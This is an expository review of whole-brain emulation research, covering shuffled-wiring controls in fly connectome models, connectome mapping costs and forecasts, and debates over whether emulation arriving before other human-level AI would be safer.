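Modellers can test whether the wiring matters by comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring, but the result depends on how they chose the rest of the model. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that modellers often adjust the unmeasured properties of neurons until the real wiring works, then give the same values to the shuffled network. The shuffled network might have worked with other values that nobody tried.

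This can favour the real wiring even when it has no advantage. Suppose that the real and shuffled networks' scores vary equally across settings, with standard deviation σ, and have a correlation of ρ. If the modeller keeps only the settings in which the real network passes some threshold, and the scores follow a bell curve, the real network will appear better by

σ(1 − ρ)λ

where λ grows as the threshold gets harder to pass. If σ is 0.1, ρ is 0.5 and half the settings pass, λ is about 0.8 and the false advantage is 0.04. Liu checked for the effect by labelling one shuffled network "real" and comparing it with another, and found a bias in favour of the one with the label.

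Tuning each network separately could fix this, but it may give one of them properties that no fly has. Liu therefore also restricted the search to properties that agree with independent measurements. In a model of odour learning, the real wiring from the Kenyon cells to their outputs was 0.09 more accurate than a shuffled version under the first two methods, but 0.09 less accurate under the third. The result depended on what share of the active Kenyon cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging of real flies suggests about 44 percent, and with that share the model with real wiring could not learn at all. Since real flies do learn, the fault must lie in the model rather than in the fly's wiring.

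Other advantages remained whichever method was used. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, and the fly's internal compass needed its real arrangement of connections to remember a direction.

A network's starting parameters can create a similar illusion. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared the fly visual network with randomly wired ones. The network with the real wiring seemed to learn faster when every network started with parameters already trained on that wiring, but the advantage disappeared when they all started from random parameters. The comparison covered only the first ten steps of training, so it doesn't rule out a later advantage.

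These problems also apply to the odour-seeking fly to some extent. Minnick and colleagues used the same settings for the real and rewired networks, and one of them, synapse strength, was the free parameter of a model with real wiring. The difference between 95 and 18 percent is large, but nobody has retuned the rewired network to see how much of the difference would remain.

### Tests that are harder to pass by accident

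A control experiment can partly answer the eLife reviewer's question about a sphinx with a fly's brain. Researchers replace the connectome in the finished model with a random or shuffled network, retrain or retune everything else, and check whether the behaviour survives. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, recommended a control of this kind in comments to The Transmitter. If the behaviour survives, it isn't evidence that the connectome matters. If it doesn't survive, the wiring matters for that behaviour, but the model's neurons may still behave unlike the animal's.

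Comparing activity inside the model with recordings from the animal catches such errors. It exposed the visual models with backwards motion cells, which did their task almost as well as the correct ones. A stronger test is to silence or activate the same neuron in the model and the animal and compare the effects. Shiu's team did this for feeding, and Pugliese and colleagues did something similar when they stimulated the neurons that drive their walking circuit. This test can't be run on the sphinx, because no neuron in a fly corresponds to any particular neuron in the worm.

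A fly has too many neurons for researchers to test every combination. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyzes the wiring and predicts that the fly's neural activity mostly divides into small groups of neurons, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the others. If experiments confirm this, researchers could test a copy one group at a time, much as Koene proposes. But because the prediction comes from the wiring, it could miss links through peptides like those in the worm.

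Many different networks can produce a rhythm, so walking in a straight line is a weak test of a brain model. Finding a way around obstacles, remembering a direction and learning from experience are stronger tests, especially if the team records in advance what would count as failure. The test conditions should also differ from those used to build the model. *Connectomes*, a recent review, describes a simulation of this kind as a twin of the wiring that runs in a single state. A fly responds differently to sugar when it is hungry, so a copy that passes only at one fixed level of appetite is incomplete.

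None of the fly studies has tested a copy of an individual. Researchers have to kill a fly to map its brain, so they have compared models of mapped flies with the behaviour of other flies. Agreement between the two can be evidence of a species-generic emulation. Testing an individual emulation would require something like the trial Sandberg and Bostrom propose, in which the emulation has to remember what the scanned animal had learned.

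## Which route is moving faster

The fly models of the past few years exist because mapping a fly's brain became affordable. How soon anyone can copy a larger brain depends on how much it costs to map, how many of its neurons researchers can record and how big a computer the model needs. Researchers can measure all three, but understanding has no obvious unit, so it is hard to compare the two routes fairly.

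### The price of a wiring diagram

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold in about 40 years, halving roughly every five years.

Mammalian neurons cost more to map because they are larger and branch more. Tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges two into one, and people have to correct the mistakes. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. He estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Mapping a whole brain for around a billion dollars would require the total cost to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for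 a human.

At the historical rate, costs would take about 35 years to fall from $1,000 to $10, and nearly 90 to fall from $1,000 to one cent. That rate is a crude guide because it comes from comparing different animals. Still, anyone who expects a mouse connectome in the 2030s is assuming that costs will fall much faster than they have so far.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million, that correcting software's errors in tracing the neurons, known as proofreading, would cost another $7 to $21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. According to Asimov Press, PATHFINDER, a newer tracing system from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would lower Wellcome's proofreading estimate to roughly $90 to $260 million, about as much as the imaging.

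Schons now sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the same essay, he estimates that the first will cost in the low hundreds of millions and only later ones in the tens of millions, an estimate that fits Wellcome's imaging costs better. His optimism also rests on tissue-swelling, which lets ordinary light microscopes replace electron microscopes, and on protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours. E11 Bio (2024), the nonprofit that developed the barcodes, expected its method to make whole-brain connectomes at least 100 times cheaper. PATHFINDER and the barcodes both reduce proofreading, so their savings overlap and the factors of 80 and 100 can't be multiplied together.

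Existing maps are still small. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. The largest human piece is the same size, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons out of about 16,000. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 percent of a mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health plans to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

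*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) also suggests that mouse connectomes could soon be within reach, with human ones further off. The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy practical for a whole mouse brain but impossible for a human one, because it would produce too much data. Its researchers have instead begun to trace the large axons of bigger brains at lower resolution. Such a map could show which regions are connected, but not the individual synapses that hold a person's memories.

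Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, 1,000 times the cost of a mouse connectome. The 2026 forum memo on emulation and the AI transition gives a similar figure for imaging with electron microscopes, but only about $4 billion for imaging swollen tissue. The cheaper option would need about 16,000 microscopes running for a year. It would also combine a fast microscope with a high-resolution method of preparing tissue, and nobody has yet used the two together at that scale.

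### Storage, memory and missing recordings

Better compression has made storage less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report AI-based methods that shrink images of brain tissue by up to 128 times. That rate would reduce an exabyte of mouse images to about 8 petabytes, and the images of a human brain to between 16 and 22 exabytes. A mouse project could afford to store 8 petabytes, but this only helps if the compression doesn't discard details that later turn out to matter.

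Memory is a tighter limit. A top 2025 graphics processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four to seven could hold a simple model of a mouse brain. Schons estimates that a human brain model would need 1 to 3 petabytes and about 20,000 processors, which would spend most of their time moving data. The forum memo estimates 10,000 to 40,000 processors, assuming five compartments per neuron.

Small brains are still hard to emulate because modellers still lack the data to set the neurons' parameters, not because of these limits. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has.

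Recording has improved greatly, but it is much further than mapping from covering a mammal's brain. In the 1980s, electrodes sampled perhaps five cells 200 times a second. Optical imaging can now sample a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. According to Asimov Press, sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second, 700 times as many. A human brain would need 17 trillion.

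A worm with 302 neurons can be harder to record than a fish with many more. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons, and only while it is held still. When it crawls, its head swings so quickly and its body bends so much that no current algorithm can track more than a third of them.

The detail-first plan needs data from small animals whose brains researchers have both recorded and mapped, and such data is only now arriving. A project to record about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then map the same brain has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* that a preliminary version of the combined data is public.

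### Measuring progress in understanding

Without a list of the brain's circuits, nobody can say what share of them researchers have explained. Explanations also differ in depth, and new findings can overturn them, as may be happening with the explanation of the oxytocin neurons. In the working paper *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) noted a similar problem in predicting how long it will take to turn scans into working models. Researchers need to know what kind of problem it is before they can choose past projects to compare it with, and by then it will be too late for the comparison to help.

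One rough measure of progress in understanding is how many circuits people can explain well enough to predict, from the explanation, what happens when someone interferes with them. The 2024 fly model's predictions about silencing and activating many neurons don't count by this measure, because they came from running a copy of the wiring.

By this measure, progress is slow and uneven. The milk reflex took decades to explain. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* quotes a passage from *The Idea of the Brain* about an even longer effort to explain the circuits that detect movement. Supporters of two rival models have argued for over half a century about how these circuits work, and a 2017 connectome of the fly's motion circuit didn't settle the debate.

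Two more encouraging cases appeared this year. One is the fly's three-neuron walking circuit. In the other, a team led by Columbia University mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish and combined the map with other data to study how the circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped with the mapping, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

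Both successes relied on wiring diagrams, so cheaper mapping speeds up understanding as well as copying. The falling price of mapping therefore doesn't show that copying is advancing faster than understanding.

Funding is another imperfect measure. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and the forum memo puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The startup Flourish raised $500 million in a single round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Its long-term bet is that neuroscientists and AI researchers can find the brain's "core algorithm", according to a Wired passage quoted in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*. But Flourish wants to build AI that uses less power, and it could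 succeed with only one or two ideas from the brain, far fewer than an emulation built from principles would need.

### What the forecasts predict

Most published forecasts say when emulation might arrive, without saying whether people will understand the brain by then.

The earliest hardware date in the 2008 roadmap was 2019, for a million-dollar computer that could run a human brain at level 4. If that takes 20,000 graphics processors, as Schons estimates, each could cost no more than $50 to stay within the million dollars. Hardware for a human brain is well behind the roadmap's schedule, though hardware for small brains is plentiful.

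Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg built a probabilistic model. An emulation needs enough computing power, a way to scan the brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model, so it arrives when the last of these does:

T(emulation) = max( T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience) )

He drew each date at random, 100,000 times. For hardware, he picked a level of detail, usually close to level 5, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, then calculated when that budget would buy enough computing power. He assumed serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and take about ten more. He gave neuroscience a much wider range of dates because he thought it was the hardest to estimate.

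Assuming emulation ever arrives, the model's median arrival date is 2064. Half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent fall before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. But when Sandberg used a different set of historical computing prices, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51 percent, and the median date moved to 2059.

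He warned readers to be very skeptical of the predictions, since they mostly combine his own guesses. In his model, "neuroscience" means being able to turn a scan into a program, not knowing what the brain's circuits compute, so the model can't predict whether we will understand the brain's principles before we can copy it.

Schons offers newer dates, based on technological trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years, given about $100 million. He guesses that, if that works, a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.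 His budget for the human emulation is lower than his estimate for a human connectome at today's prices, so it depends on mapping continuing to get cheaper.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute repeated the figure of three to eight years and put human emulation a few decades away. Its article describes the same 2025 report that Schons led, so it isn't independent support. Schons's forecast is for generic brains, and he calls copying a particular person's memories and personality a further and more speculative step.

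| Forecast | Method | Result | Does it compare the routes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extrapolated computing trends | Million-dollar hardware for a human brain in 2019 (level 4) or 2044 (level 6) | No |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Random scenarios based on his own assumptions | Human emulation by 2064, at even odds | No |
| Byrnes, 2021 | Personal guess | Human emulation in perhaps 100 years, brain-like AI possibly in 20 or 30 | Partly |
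| Schons, 2026 | Trends and expert conversations | Fly in 3 to 8 years, mouse in the 2030s, human by the late 2040s | No |
| Forum memo, 2026 | One author's judgement and cost estimates | Human emulation after human-level AI | Only with AI |

Byrnes comes closest to comparing the routes. Discussing Koene's 2021 interview, he guessed that emulation was something like a century away, "although really who knows". He wouldn't rule out people understanding the brain's algorithms well enough within 20 or 30 years to build an AI that uses similar ones. But that AI would not be an emulation of anyone, so even he doesn't estimate how long it would take to emulate a brain from its principles.

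AI researchers' views on whether emulation is a main route to human-level AI depend heavily on which researchers are asked. In a survey KatjaGrace describes, nobody in a group of leading AI authors named it as one, while 46 percent of a group from a conference on general AI did.

Which technology matures last also affects how much warning people will get. If hardware comes last, as in most of Sandberg's scenarios, researchers will emulate smaller animals for years before they have enough computing power for a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow a long period of apparent failure, and there may already be enough computers to run many copies. For brains the size of a fly's, neuroscience is clearly coming last. For human brains, computing is still expensive enough that either hardware or neuroscience could come last.

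### What AI speeds up

AI already does much of the work of mapping a brain. After a microscope has imaged thin slices of tissue, a program matches the patches in neighbouring slices that belong to the same cell. PATHFINDER was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, so it can check whether joining two fragments would produce the shape of a real neuron. Januszewski and Jain report that adding synthetic neurons to its training data has since made it faster and more accurate.

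The finished maps have grown as a result. In 2020, Google and Janelia released a map of half a fly brain, with 25,000 neurons. Their map of a male fly's complete nervous system, published this September, has more than six times as many. But people still spend years checking and labelling the neurons of a single fly. Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's proofreading speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or five years if 170 pieces were processed at once, around the clock.

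Imaging would have to keep up. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, now wants to use the same high-speed approach across biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

The evidence that AI speeds up theory is weaker, because neuroscientists still disagree about whether networks that predict brain activity explain any of it. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hopes its model will deepen understanding, but it still has ten recording campaigns to carry out.

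In the longer run, AI may help theory more than scanning. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole path to emulation, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemistry. The forum memo similarly estimates that even with superintelligent help, a human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year, since someone must still grow neurons, stain tissue and run the microscopes.

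By contrast, AI that reasons well could work on many of Byrnes's puzzles without waiting for slow lab steps such as setting a gel. It would still have to test its ideas on animals, which is slow too, but each test can be much smaller than a scan of a whole brain. If that is right, better AI could help understanding catch up even while it makes connectomes cheaper.

### Why the order matters

Much of the interest in which route comes first comes from people worried about advanced AI. In an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level AI. Salamon gave reasons for this view in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* People already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose trustworthy candidates to emulate and design institutions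 to keep them honest. Many copies of these emulations could then run at high speed, which would make it easier to monitor later, less human AIs.

The plan works only if emulation comes before other kinds of human-level AI, including what Eth (2017) calls neuromorphic AI, which researchers build by studying the brain and borrowing some of its key features. The neuromorphic route has a head start because researchers can borrow the brain's learning method without copying anyone's memories.

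Byrnes estimates in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that any period in which people have emulations but no other brain-like AI would last a couple of years at most. He pictures an emulation as a readable program filled with numbers from a scan. Once people can write the program, they can leave out the scan and let the program learn from scratch. They could also replace its human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price, or give it ten times as much cortex.

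The essay that calls emulation research net harmful uses this worry to argue against the research. It accepts that a finished emulation might be worth the risk, because it would have human values. But it argues that progress will be gradual, and that researchers will be able to emulate parts of a brain, such as the way a neuron learns over days, long before they can emulate a whole person. AI developers could use whatever makes those parts powerful without copying anything that makes people kind. A project that got most of the way to emulation would then have increased the danger without delivering the benefit.

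According to the essay, a team that tried to avoid this by copying the brain without explaining any of it would already be able to copy a piece of cortex by the time it could copy a whole one. In practice, the team would also test its methods on small pieces and train networks to fill gaps in the data. A network trained only to work well might not work the way a human brain does. If, to be safe, the team left out the slow chemistry of learning, the copy would behave like a person for perhaps a minute and be little more useful than a language model.

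This argument is much stronger against some kinds of research than others. The author defines emulation research as work that helps reproduce the algorithms behind human intelligence, and accepts that mapping connections without trying to explain them may do more good than harm. By that definition, most of the money in the mouse connectome estimates would go to work that the argument barely applies to. The argument applies more strongly to the detail-first plan, which aims to find general rules for how neurons respond and change.

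The forum memo suggests that the effect is tiny. It estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to progress in AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. This estimate is a useful check on the size of the worry but doesn't fully answer it. The critic agrees that few ideas have passed from brains to AI so far, but expects the dangerous ones to appear when emulation is much closer, and past contributions are weak evidence about that stage. The critic's claim is hard to test, though, because any harmless partial emulation can count as too early to matter.

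If Flourish, a well-funded company, is already looking for the brain's core algorithm, emulation researchers may add little by finding parts of it first. The critic replies that a second, more determined group could still find things the company would miss.

The reply that has strengthened most since 2009 is that building AI may not require knowledge of the brain. Language models have advanced quickly without any detailed account of how neurons learn, and the memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, with emulation arriving later. In that case, partial knowledge of the brain would do less harm because AI developers would have less use for it. The original hope that emulations would supervise the first human-level AIs would also fail, because the emulations would not exist yet.
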